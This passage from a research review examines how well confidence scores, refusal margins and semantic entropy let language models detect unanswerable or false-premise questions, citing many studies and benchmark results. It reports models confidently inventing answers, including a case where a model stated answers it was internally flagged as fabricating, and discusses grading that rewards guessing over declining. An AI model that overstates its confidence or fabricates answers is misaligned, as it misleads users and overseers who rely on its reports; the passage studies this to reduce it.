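Wagner tested this on SelfAware, a dataset that Yin and colleagues published in 2023. Its unanswerable questions have no determinate answer, and many are philosophical, such as why the universe exists. Its answerable questions are factual and come from other sources. Wagner gave five models 150 questions of each kind (120 for one of them), asked for answers of a few words, and sorted the responses into correct answers, wrong answers, and answers to unanswerable questions.

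The confidence score combined two features, the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy at the first token. Wagner trained one small classifier to predict correctness from these features and another to predict answerability, so a badly chosen weighting of the features can't explain a poor result. The table shows both classifiers' AUROCs on held-out questions.

| Model | Answerable questions answered correctly | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for answerability |
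|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 28% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 37% | 0.64 | 0.54 |

For every model, confidence predicted correctness better than it predicted answerability. To show why, Wagner compared the three groups' average confidence with their average on a second score, which a classifier computes from the model's hidden states (discussed in a later section). These are the averages for Gemma, in standardized units.

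| Group | Answer confidence | Answerability score from hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable questions | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence is high for correct answers and low for both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold can therefore separate correct answers from the other two groups, but it can't separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions. The second score can separate those two because it is high for both correct and wrong answers and low for unanswerable questions.

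On all five models, confidence differed by 0.82 to 1.03 units between correct and wrong answers, but by at most 0.32 units between wrong answers and unanswerable questions. On Gemma, confidence was slightly higher for unanswerable questions than for wrong answers, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

A threshold still helps, because it rejects unanswerable questions about as often as it rejects wrong answers. If each group's confidence on Gemma followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one, a threshold halfway between the averages for correct and wrong answers would accept about 69% of the correct answers, 31% of the wrong ones and 37% of the answers to unanswerable questions.

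### The effect of a model's accuracy

The low AUROCs for answerability are partly due to how often these models were wrong. If a model gets a share *a* of the answerable questions right, its AUROC for answerability is a weighted average of two comparisons:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answerability}} = a \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct vs unanswerable}} + (1 - a) \times \text{AUROC}_{\text{wrong vs unanswerable}}$$

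With the same normal distributions, the first comparison gives about 0.72 for Gemma and the second about 0.45. Gemma was right on 28% of the answerable questions, so the weighted average is 0.52, close to the 0.56 that Wagner measured. If Gemma had been right on 90%, with nothing else changed, the average would be 0.69. A more accurate model could therefore score higher on this test even if its confidence in answers to unanswerable questions stayed the same.

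The first table fits this explanation fairly well. Among the first four models, the AUROC for answerability rises with accuracy. Qwen2.5 14B breaks the pattern, but its confidence was also the worst at predicting correctness. Wagner ran that model with its weights compressed to 4 bits and checked the effects of compression only on a smaller model, so compression may have contributed to the result.

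The samples were also small. Gemma gave about 42 correct answers, and only half the questions were available for testing, so the 95% interval for its correctness AUROC runs from 0.71 to 0.93. Wagner computed confidence from a single answer to each question, and sampling several might give different results, as a later section discusses.

### False premises from the same forum

Many of SelfAware's unanswerable questions can be identified by their vocabulary alone, so Wagner repeated the test on CREPE, whose questions all come from the same Reddit forum. Wagner sampled 500 questions with a false premise and 500 without, none longer than 300 characters. A typical false-premise question might ask why people use only ten percent of their brains.

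Answer confidence separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, depending on the model. Training a classifier on the two confidence features made almost no difference (0.50 to 0.58). Wagner's word-only classifier scored 0.59, slightly above the best of these results.

This result doesn't prove that confidence contains no information about false premises, for two reasons. First, good answers on this forum run to several sentences, so Wagner couldn't grade the short replies as right or wrong. If the models answered many of the sound questions badly, those answers would pull the AUROC toward 0.5, as they seem to have done on SelfAware. Second, Wagner told the models to answer in a few words, which can suppress corrections, as in the earlier Zuckerberg example. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B explicitly challenged none of the premises in a sample of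 120 false-premise questions.

Studies of other models and other types of question have found similar results. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) reports that the answer probabilities of Pythia, a family of open models, overlapped heavily between answerable and unanswerable questions. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tested InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images, on 2,000 questions, half of them unanswerable. Its confidence and its entropy each separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.54.

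### Invented countries and obscure ones

Confidence worked much better when Wagner asked Gemma 2 2B ordinary factual questions about countries that don't exist. It separated these questions from the same kinds of questions about well-known countries with an AUROC of 0.90. Gemma has no facts linked to an invented name, so it presumably spreads its probability over many possible answers.

Another of Wagner's tests seems to contradict this, but the countries it labels "unknown" are real. The test covers capitals, official languages and currencies, and each group of items includes a well-known country and an "unknown" one. Wagner chose the "unknown" countries, such as Comoros and Nauru, because they are obscure, and counted any answer about them as an error, even a correct one. Using confidence to detect these countries gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.55.

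A model is right to answer with high confidence that the capital of Comoros is Moroni. The test therefore concerns what a model can be relied on to know, and its low AUROCs are not evidence that confidence fails to identify unanswerable questions. The models could still be confidently wrong about these countries, which would be a problem, but the AUROCs alone can't distinguish that from confident correct answers. The test is also small, with 28 groups for two of the relations and 59 for capitals.

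The results for classifiers suggest that unanswerable questions should be harder to detect the more they resemble answerable ones. Wagner's test results only partly fit this pattern.

| Test | AUROC from the question's words alone | AUROC from answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAware | 0.87 | 0.54–0.67 |
| CREPE | 0.59 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Invented countries (Gemma 2 2B only) | — | 0.90 |

Confidence fails to separate unanswerable questions from answerable ones in CREPE, as expected, since the two kinds are alike. But it also fails to identify most of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, even though their vocabulary makes them easy to recognize. Confidence does identify most of the questions about invented countries, which could differ from ordinary questions by a single name.

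How closely a question resembles the training data overall may matter less than whether it leads the model to one probable reply. Questions about why the universe exists or about unused parts of the brain have stock answers, but a question about an invented country has none. The cat-and-dog classifier was confident about the fox for a similar reason, since it used only the pupils. Three tests, one of them on a single small model, are too few to establish this, but they are a reason not to define "near" by wording alone.

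### The probability of declining

The probability that the model will decline to answer separates unanswerable questions from answerable ones better than the probability of the answer it gives.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, gave two models questions and passages from SQuAD 2.0 and told them to write "UNANSWERABLE" if the passage didn't contain the answer. They measured the probability of that reply before the model had written anything, and used labeled examples to convert it into an estimated probability that the question was answerable. They tested these estimates on 1,312 new questions, half of them unanswerable, using the Brier loss, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for answerable, 0 for unanswerable). The loss was 0.097 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.119 for Gemma 2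 9B, compared with 0.25 for always estimating 50%.

Obvious cues in the wording can't explain the models' success, because classifiers that used only the words or the word count were right on 51% to 54% of the new questions, averaged over the two kinds. Here, output probabilities clearly detect near-distribution questions.

The benefit depended on how well the model already declined unanswerable questions. On all 11,873 questions in the official development set, Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced an answer with an abstention whenever the estimate fell below a threshold. They graded with F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words and full credit for declining an unanswerable question. Gemma's score rose from 70.7 to 78.1, but Qwen's rose only from 81.5 to 81.7. Always abstaining would have scored about 50. Kamath and colleagues' answer-confidence threshold barely beat always abstaining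 on SQuAD 2.0, but their version of BERT had no way to decline on its own.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, used a similar score that doesn't depend on a fixed reply. They collected 17 tokens that often begin a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Their margin is the highest logit among all other tokens minus the highest logit among these 17, measured just before the model starts its reply:

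$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \notin \mathcal{A}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t(x)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of 17 tokens and $z_t(x)$ is the logit of token *t*. A positive margin indicates that the model is about to answer, and the sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. In one example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on an unanswerable question, so its most likely first token for an answer was about 26 times as probable as its most likely first token for a refusal.

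The researchers tested ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, KUQ and MuSiQue. KUQ has open-domain questions with no definitive answer. MuSiQue has questions that each require several documents, one of which the researchers removed. The table gives averages over the ten models, along with the range for the AUROC. The last two columns show the results when the system answers whenever the margin is at least zero.

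| Dataset | AUROC of the margin | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 0.79 (0.68–0.91) | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.79 (0.64–0.87) | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 0.86 (0.80–0.91) | 10% | 42% |

These AUROCs are mostly well above Wagner's for SelfAware. The difference isn't only due to passages, because KUQ's questions come without them. A likely explanation is the previous section's distinction between the form and content of an answer. The margin measures form, meaning how close the model is to replying with something other than an answer. The mean log-probability of a short answer depends mostly on content, meaning which answer the model prefers once it has started to give one.

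Errors remain common at a threshold of zero, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Some of these errors may come from the labels. One KUQ question asks whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels it unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but Llama 3B answered that they could, which is hardly a fabrication.

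### Confident refusals

Answer confidence can also fail to separate the two kinds of question when a model has learned to decline. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) measured entropy on 100 questions whose answers a model could know and 100 whose answers it couldn't. Models trained to decline wrote "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy didn't distinguish their refusals from confident correct answers.

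A refusal that passes the confidence threshold is mostly harmless in a deployed system, since refusing is the right reply to an unanswerable question. But it distorts tests that count high confidence on an unanswerable question as a failure. If some replies in Wagner's SelfAware test were confident refusals, his AUROCs understate how well a system would do if it abstained through both refusals and the confidence threshold.

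Models also made up answers with low entropy. On questions about citations, the entropy ranking was reversed, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* concludes that a system has to look citations up. It also warns that a threshold chosen on equal numbers of knowable and unknowable questions won't carry over to a service where the proportions differ. The same problem applies to most of the other tests here, which also used balanced samples.

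### Mathematics problems with a missing condition

Removing a single fact from an arithmetic problem can make it unanswerable, even though it still reads like a textbook exercise. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (2024) describes a dataset built this way. Two annotators altered ordinary problems, and three volunteers checked the results. The final set has 2,600 answerable problems and 2,600 unanswerable ones.

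*When Not to Answer* (2024) gives an example that a GPT model got wrong. Paige had 43 math problems and 12 science problems, and finished 44 of them at school. How many math problems did she have left? The model subtracted 44 from the total of 55 and answered 11, which is the number of problems left in both subjects together. She could have had anywhere from 0 to 11 math problems left. Each step of the model's calculation is routine, so there is little reason to expect the model to assign any of them a low probability.

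*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) examined token probabilities on problems with missing information. In one geometry question with a missing condition, the model assumed a standard setup, chose the circle's radius itself and calculated distances, with low entropy over much of the early part of its solution. The paper attributes this to the many similar contest problems the model has probably seen. On a set of problems with missing premises, average entropy per token was 0.28 for the original model, 0.33 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 0.45 after training that taught the model to check for missing conditions.

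These averages show that a model can fill in a missing fact without much uncertainty. Without the same measurement on complete problems, they can't establish how well a threshold would work. Averaging over a long solution could also hide a brief rise in entropy when the model makes up the missing fact.

### Larger models

Wagner's largest model has 14 billion parameters, and he doesn't claim that the pattern holds at 70 billion or more. Kumaran and colleagues tested large models, including DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, only on answerable questions.

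Nguyen and colleagues tested their margin on somewhat larger models. On SelfAware, a threshold of zero gave the right decision for 64% of questions with Gemma 3 4B, 71% with the 12B version and 75% with the 27B version. The Qwen 3.5 models did not improve with size in this way, with 64% at 4B, 54% at 9B and 62% at 35B. On HotpotQA, where the researchers made questions unanswerable by replacing the supporting passages with misleading ones, the same threshold gave the right decision at least 82% of the time for every model.

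The evidence on the strongest models of 2025 is about verbal abstention, where a model says that it can't answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that larger models were little better at declining to answer. These results don't show how well a confidence threshold would work on those models.

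## Why do models answer false-premise questions with confidence?

A wrong answer to a false-premise question gets past a confidence threshold only if the model answers the question and puts most of its probability on a single answer. For example, if a user asks when Zuckerberg started Google, the model has to reply with a year instead of a correction, and it has to favor one year strongly. Most of the causes that researchers have proposed explain only one of these two behaviors. A cause that only makes the model answer would lead to errors, but a threshold could still catch many of them.

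### How often models accept a false premise

In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple ships on its devices and lets outside developers build into apps. They also tested three open models of similar size. Each model got 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions as controls. They counted a reply as an abstention if the model declined to answer or challenged the premise, and as a confident confabulation if the model gave a substantive answer and rated its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100.

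| Model | False-premise questions answered confidently |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% |
| Ministral 3B | 7.3% |

Apple's model wrongly declined only 0.7% of the controls, which is one question in 150.

Apple doesn't give developers token probabilities, so "confident" here refers to a rating that the model writes for its own answer. On ordinary factual questions, that rating averaged 98.8 and separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.47. Because nearly every answer was rated close to 99, calling the confabulations confident adds little beyond the fact that the model answered. A threshold on this rating would be useless, but the audit doesn't establish whether confidence based on token probabilities would have worked better.

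Part of the gap between the models may come from how they were run. Apple's model had to write its replies into a fixed structure, while the others ran on a hosted service in their usual configuration. A fixed structure can make corrections less likely, as the instruction to reply with only a year did in the earlier Zuckerberg example. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out an effect from such differences. They also graded replies by matching set phrases, so an unusually worded correction may have counted as a confabulation.

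*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) used a much larger set of questions, covering 62,411 concepts that don't exist. Jung and Gonen recombined parts of real terms and names to make concepts such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and kept only combinations that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A second language model judged whether each reply was an abstention. Any other reply counted as a hallucination, meaning a plausible falsehood.

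Six widely used open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters hallucinated on 16.2% of questions about whether a concept existed and 33.4% of questions about what it meant. On average, a model therefore explained at least 17% of the concepts even though it would not confirm that they existed when asked directly. Asking what a concept means assumes that it exists, and that assumption alone seems to account for about half of the invented explanations.

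Hallucination rates varied even more between models than between questions. Gemma 3 12B hallucinated on 73.3% of questions and Llama 3.1 8B on 7.3%. Models that abstained more on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of this difference is general caution. Some of the hallucinations are also fairly harmless. For example, a model that explains the invented term "levamisole dermatitis" as skin inflammation caused by the drug levamisole gives the correct literal meaning of the words.

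Fewer false-premise results have been published for the strongest models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, lists an honesty rate of 80.0% on false premises, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Jung and Gonen report that frontier models fail to abstain on some invented concepts, especially when the question presumes that the concepts exist.

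### Hard questions that do have answers

Newer figures for frontier models mostly come from difficult factual questions, which a model should decline if it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks such questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with declined questions counting as zero. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, even though the benchmark's current version leaves out questions that had become too easy.

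Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly, so a net score of 67 means it gets about 12% wrong and gives partial answers or none to the other 9%. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not correct. For Fable 5.2, this works out to roughly 57%. Two Gemini 4 models have the lowest rate, at 4%.

A model can have a high hallucination rate on this benchmark without being overconfident. Fable 5.2 is right on about 87% of the questions it attempts, and even a perfectly calibrated model would make mistakes if it answered whenever it was more than half sure. A model can also get a low rate by declining almost every question, even if it can't tell which ones it would get wrong. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with only about a billion parameters.

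Accuracy and hallucination can rise together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that, on the public questions from the same benchmark, the model was right 11% more often than Claude Opus 4.8 but also wrong 6% more often, because it declined less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that it also gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Claude Mythos 5, with almost the same net score. These results come from obscure questions that have an answer, so they can't be used as a false-premise rate.

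### Familiar names turn off a default refusal

One proposed cause is that some chat models refuse by default and answer only when they recognize what a question is about. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's internal activity into features, most of which respond to one recognizable concept, and tracked how the features strengthen or weaken one another. They compared asking which sport Michael Jordan plays with asking the same about Michael Batkin, a name the model had no facts about.

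1. The format of a question to an assistant activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
2. An unfamiliar name, such as Batkin, activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the "can't answer" group.
3. A familiar name, such as Jordan, activates "known answer" features instead, and these weaken the features that favor refusal.
4. With refusal out of the way, the strongest association in the question supplies the reply. For Jordan and sport, that is basketball.

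When Lindsey and colleagues then turned up the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess.

The third step is the weak point, because a name can be familiar even if the fact in question is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper in his field, on image classification, that three other people wrote. Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal.

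In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a similar mechanism in other models. They sorted films, songs, cities and athletes by whether Gemma 2 could recall facts about them. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that were active on known entities of all four kinds and others that were active on unknown ones. Amplifying an "unknown" feature made the chat version of the model refuse questions about famous entities, and amplifying a "known" feature made it invent facts about obscure ones. They had found these features in the base model, before any chat training, so training a model to refuse seems to build on a representation of familiarity that it already has.

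The question about Zuckerberg and Google contains two of the most familiar names in technology. If this account is right, both names weaken the refusal, and no step checks whether the question links them correctly. The model then answers 1998, the year it strongly associates with Google. Familiarity can therefore make a model answer and also concentrate its probability on one answer, because names familiar enough to suppress refusal tend to have strong associations. Of the proposed causes, this one comes closest to predicting confident errors.

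It also fits Wagner's results, since confidence flagged questions about invented countries but was nearly useless on CREPE's questions about mostly familiar subjects.

Applying the findings about familiar names to false premises is still an extrapolation, because both studies used unknown entities or unknown facts and neither tested a false relation between two familiar things. The causal experiments also measured whether the model answered, not how much probability it gave the answer. Lindsey and colleagues add that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

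Jung and Gonen's invented concepts complicate this account. Each is unfamiliar as a whole, so a model that refuses by default should decline to explain it. Llama 3.1 8B usually declined, but Gemma 3 12B usually did not. Familiar parts may be enough to suppress a refusal, as in "triathlon at the Shooting Championships", which is made up of ordinary sporting words. But Llama received the same words, so the strength of the default must also differ between models.

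### Confident errors on questions a model can answer

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain every false answer a model gives. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for questions that a model consistently answers correctly. They then made small changes to the prompt that should not affect the answer, and kept the cases where the model then answered incorrectly. They measured the model's certainty about these wrong answers using its token probabilities and how much the meaning varied across several sampled answers.

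The models gave many of the wrong answers with low certainty, but gave some with as much certainty as correct answers. This happened in several models, both before and after instruction tuning. A threshold high enough to catch these errors would also withhold many correct answers. Missing knowledge does not explain the errors, because the same model answers the original prompt correctly.

A false premise could be a change of this kind. A model that correctly names Google's founders when asked directly may still answer "1998" to the question about Zuckerberg, because that question doesn't ask who founded the company. Jung and Gonen's comparison between asking whether a concept exists and asking what it means is consistent with this, though they counted replies and did not measure certainty.

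Simhi and colleagues show that confident errors of this kind exist, but their finding describes the errors more than it explains them. All their questions had correct answers, so the share of confident errors they found can't be applied to false-premise questions.

Current models can also word a reply more confidently than their internal state warrants. Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Its researchers also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. When an early version of Opus 5 invented facts, these descriptions often labeled the content as fabricated. The researchers had mostly chosen transcripts that other monitoring had flagged as concerning, so this doesn't show how often it happens. But where the descriptions did label the content as fabricated, the model had information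 about the error, and we still need to explain why it gave the answer anyway.

### Why pretraining produces false answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining produces errors even if the training text contains none. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of recognizing them. Suppose a classifier receives a mixture of statements, half valid and drawn from the training distribution *p*, and half picked at random from the set *E* of plausible errors. Any base model can serve as this classifier by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible errors.

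Let *V* be the set of valid statements, $\hat{p}$ the model's distribution, and *A* the set of statements that the model labels valid. The rate at which the model generates errors then has a lower bound:

$$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat{p}(A) - p(A)|$$

Here $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the mixture that the model labels wrongly, and *δ* measures how far the model's total probability for *A* is from the true one.

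The proof is short. The model gives every error inside *A* a probability above 1/|*E*|, so their total probability is at least |*E* ∩ *A*|/|*E*|. The true distribution has a probability of 1 − *p*(*A*) outside *A*, all of it on valid statements that the model has mislabeled. The model's own probability outside *A* is therefore at least 1 − *p*(*A*) − *δ*. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of the model's probability there, because each has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, so errors outside *A* have a probability of at least 1 − *p*(*A*) − *δ* − |*V*|/|*E*|. Adding the two lower bounds gives the result, and the factor of 2 appears because errors and valid statements each make up half of the mixture.

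Suppose users ask for the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and the model has learned 80 of them perfectly but has no information about the other 20. Each person has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |*V*|/|*E*| is 2/364, about 0.005. The training text gives the right date for everyone. The table compares three ways the model might answer questions about the other 20 people.

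| Reply for the 20 unknown birthdays | Error rate | *δ* | Lower bound on errors | Errors withheld by a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 365 dates | 19.9% | 0 | 19.5% | All |
| One wrong date, with probability 1 | 20% | 0.2 | None | None |
| "I don't know", with probability 1 | 0% | 0.2 | None | No errors to withhold |

In the first row, the model mislabels a fifth of the valid statements and none of the errors, which is 10% of the mixture. Doubling this and subtracting 0.005 gives a bound almost equal to the true error rate. In the other two rows, *δ* cancels the bound, although one model is always wrong about the 20 people and the other never is.

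The theorem therefore predicts errors, but not confident ones. It guarantees mistakes only when *δ* is small, and in the birthday case a small *δ* means the model gives each wrong date a probability of about 0.3%. A confidence threshold can easily catch such mistakes. The theorem does not cover a model that concentrates its probability on one wrong date.

Kalai and colleagues expect *δ* to be small after pretraining, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues gave for the good calibration of base models. One of Kalai and colleagues' examples resembles the first row of the table. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. The model had already been through chat training, which evidently had not taught it to decline. Because its answer changed each time, it probably assigned none of those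 dates a high probability.

The theory also estimates how many such facts a model will lack. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, because the share that appears once approximates the share that never appears. The full theorem subtracts a correction of (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training examples. At 10,000 examples, the correction is 0.90, which exceeds the 20% share, so the theorem gives no useful lower bound. At 100 million, the correction is 0.015, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 18% if *δ* is zero.

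Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only in calibrated base models, not in every language model as some researchers have claimed. A system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator could answer the questions these cover and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would lack most of what makes a language model useful. Other theoretical work they cite finds a similar trade-off, in which a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

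The theorem does not apply well to false-premise questions. No year correctly answers the question about Zuckerberg and Google, so the valid replies are corrections, which a model can word in thousands of ways. If each wording counts separately, valid replies can outnumber the plausible wrong years, which pushes |*V*|/|*E*| above 1 and makes the bound vacuous. The proof also assumes that users' questions come from the same distribution as the training data.

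Kalai and colleagues discuss two other sources of error that are more relevant to false premises, though they prove nothing about either. One is unusual questions that resemble common ones, such as which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. The other is false statements in the training text. If many web pages repeat that people use only ten percent of their brains, a model that predicts text well will give the myth and its usual explanations a high probability. This predicts confident errors only for popular misconceptions, and later training reduces some of those errors. False training text can't explain a confident answer to the question about Zuckerberg, because few people believe that he founded Google.

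### Grading that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and 0 if it declines, and guessing has the higher average score however small the chance. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. In the tenth, a language model scores each reply from 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might score lower than an answer containing a falsehood.

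They propose telling the model the price of a mistake. The instructions would name a threshold *t*, and a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering beats declining when

$$q - (1 - q)\,\frac{t}{1 - t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to *q* > *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (the paper prints 2, evidently a slip) and 9 points for 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the model with a 30% chance loses 0.4 points on average by guessing.

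The penalty for wrong answers can change which model ranks higher. If the differences between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 are percentage points of all questions, Opus 5 leads by 11 points under ordinary grading and by 5 with a penalty of 1, the penalty AA-Omniscience uses. With the same answers and a penalty of 3, it would trail by 7 points. A developer who optimizes for ordinary grading therefore has good reason to prefer the model that declines less.

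This is evidence about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the grading changed how a model behaves. Benchmark scores also differ from the rewards developers use in training, which are mostly private. Wei Xing argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that people used to confident answers would abandon an assistant that often said it didn't know. If so, developers would have a reason to reward guessing even if every benchmark changed. An explicit confidence threshold partly answers this objection, since an app could set it low for casual questions and high for medical ones.

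For false premises, the mix of questions in a test may matter more than the credit given for "I don't know". Even if a grader gives full credit for corrections, a model can earn it only on questions that need one. Suppose a model detects 90% of false premises, wrongly suspects 5% of sound questions, and answers 80% of sound questions correctly when it doesn't challenge them. If 2% of the questions have false premises, challenging every question it suspects gains 1.8 points per hundred questions but loses 3.9, so its score falls. If 25% do, roughly the share that Yu and colleagues found on the Reddit forum, it gains 22.5 points and loses 3.0.

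This pressure explains why a model might answer even when it has some information that a premise is false, as Opus 5 seems to have had about its own inventions. It doesn't explain why one answer should have a high probability. A model trained to guess could still spread its probability over many years, in which case a confidence threshold would make it abstain. A confident error also requires the probability to concentrate on one answer, which can happen when there is a strong association like the one between Google and 1998. Later training might concentrate it further. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, those questions all had a correct option, and the plots don't isolate the effect of rewarding guesses.

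## Do repeated sampling, self-assessment or longer reasoning help?

A threshold on one answer's probability misses errors that the model makes with confidence. A developer can try to catch these errors by having the same model answer a question several times, judge its own answer, or reason at length before replying. All three methods need more compute than scoring a single answer, and none adds information from outside the model.

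### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question repeatedly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and in a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues used it to detect false answers. Agnimo and colleagues included it among the 46 scores they compared.

1. The model writes ten answers, choosing each token at random according to its probabilities.
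2. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore belong together.
3. The probability of a group is the sum of its answers' sequence likelihoods, divided by the sum for all ten answers.
4. The score is the entropy of these group probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} q_m \log q_m$$

Here *M* is the number of groups and $q_m$ is the probability of group *m*. The score is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they are equally likely and all mean different things. The invented examples in the table give every answer equal weight for simplicity.

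| Question | Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris (10, in three wordings) | 0 |
| Name one princess in *Frozen*. | Elsa (7), Anna (3) | 0.61 |
| What is the founding year of the University of Tartu? | 1802 (4), 1632 (3), 1820 (2), 1803 (1) | 1.28 |
| What did Julius Caesar dream on his tenth birthday? | ten different dreams | 2.30 |
| When did Zuckerberg start Google? | 1998 (10) | 0 |

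Suppose the system withholds its answer whenever the entropy is above 0.5. It correctly withholds the scattered guesses about Tartu and Caesar. It also gives the answer about Paris, which a single-answer threshold might have withheld because the model split its probability between three wordings. But it gives the wrong answer about Zuckerberg, because the model makes the same mistake every time and the entropy is therefore zero. It also withholds the answer about the princess, although Elsa and Anna are both right.

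Sampling can reveal a false premise if the model sometimes corrects it. If the model had answered 1998 six times and corrected the premise four times, the entropy would be 0.67, and the system would abstain even if the reply it was about to show was a correction.

Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem of repeated errors. A model that answers 1998 with a probability of 0.95 will give that answer in all ten samples about 60% of the time. A thousand samples would almost certainly include some other answers, but the entropy would still be only about 0.20, because that is the entropy of the model's distribution.

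Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, generalize this objection, arguing that most uncertainty scores for language models are a form of clustering, which can measure whether answers are consistent but not whether they are correct. They add that semantic entropy depends on the number of samples, the randomness of the sampling and how strict the smaller model's criterion for matching answers is. If the smaller model wrongly separates two wordings of the same answer, the score rises even though the model being tested is not uncertain.

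As evidence, they compared the questions that different scores rated most uncertain, using Qwen2.5 32B on a set of science questions. Of the questions in the most uncertain 10% under either semantic entropy or P(True), a self-assessment score, only 8% were in that group under both. Two random lists would share about 5%, so the two scores hardly agreed on which questions were most uncertain. This is a good reason not to treat any one score as *the* model's uncertainty, and it weakens the claim that all the scores measure nearly the same thing.

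### Questions with several right answers

Inconsistent answers are good evidence of error if a question has only one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove this and explain why it stops being true when several answers are right. They define a model's error on a question as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, and the model's distribution over meanings, $p$:

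$$\text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y) \log \frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}$$

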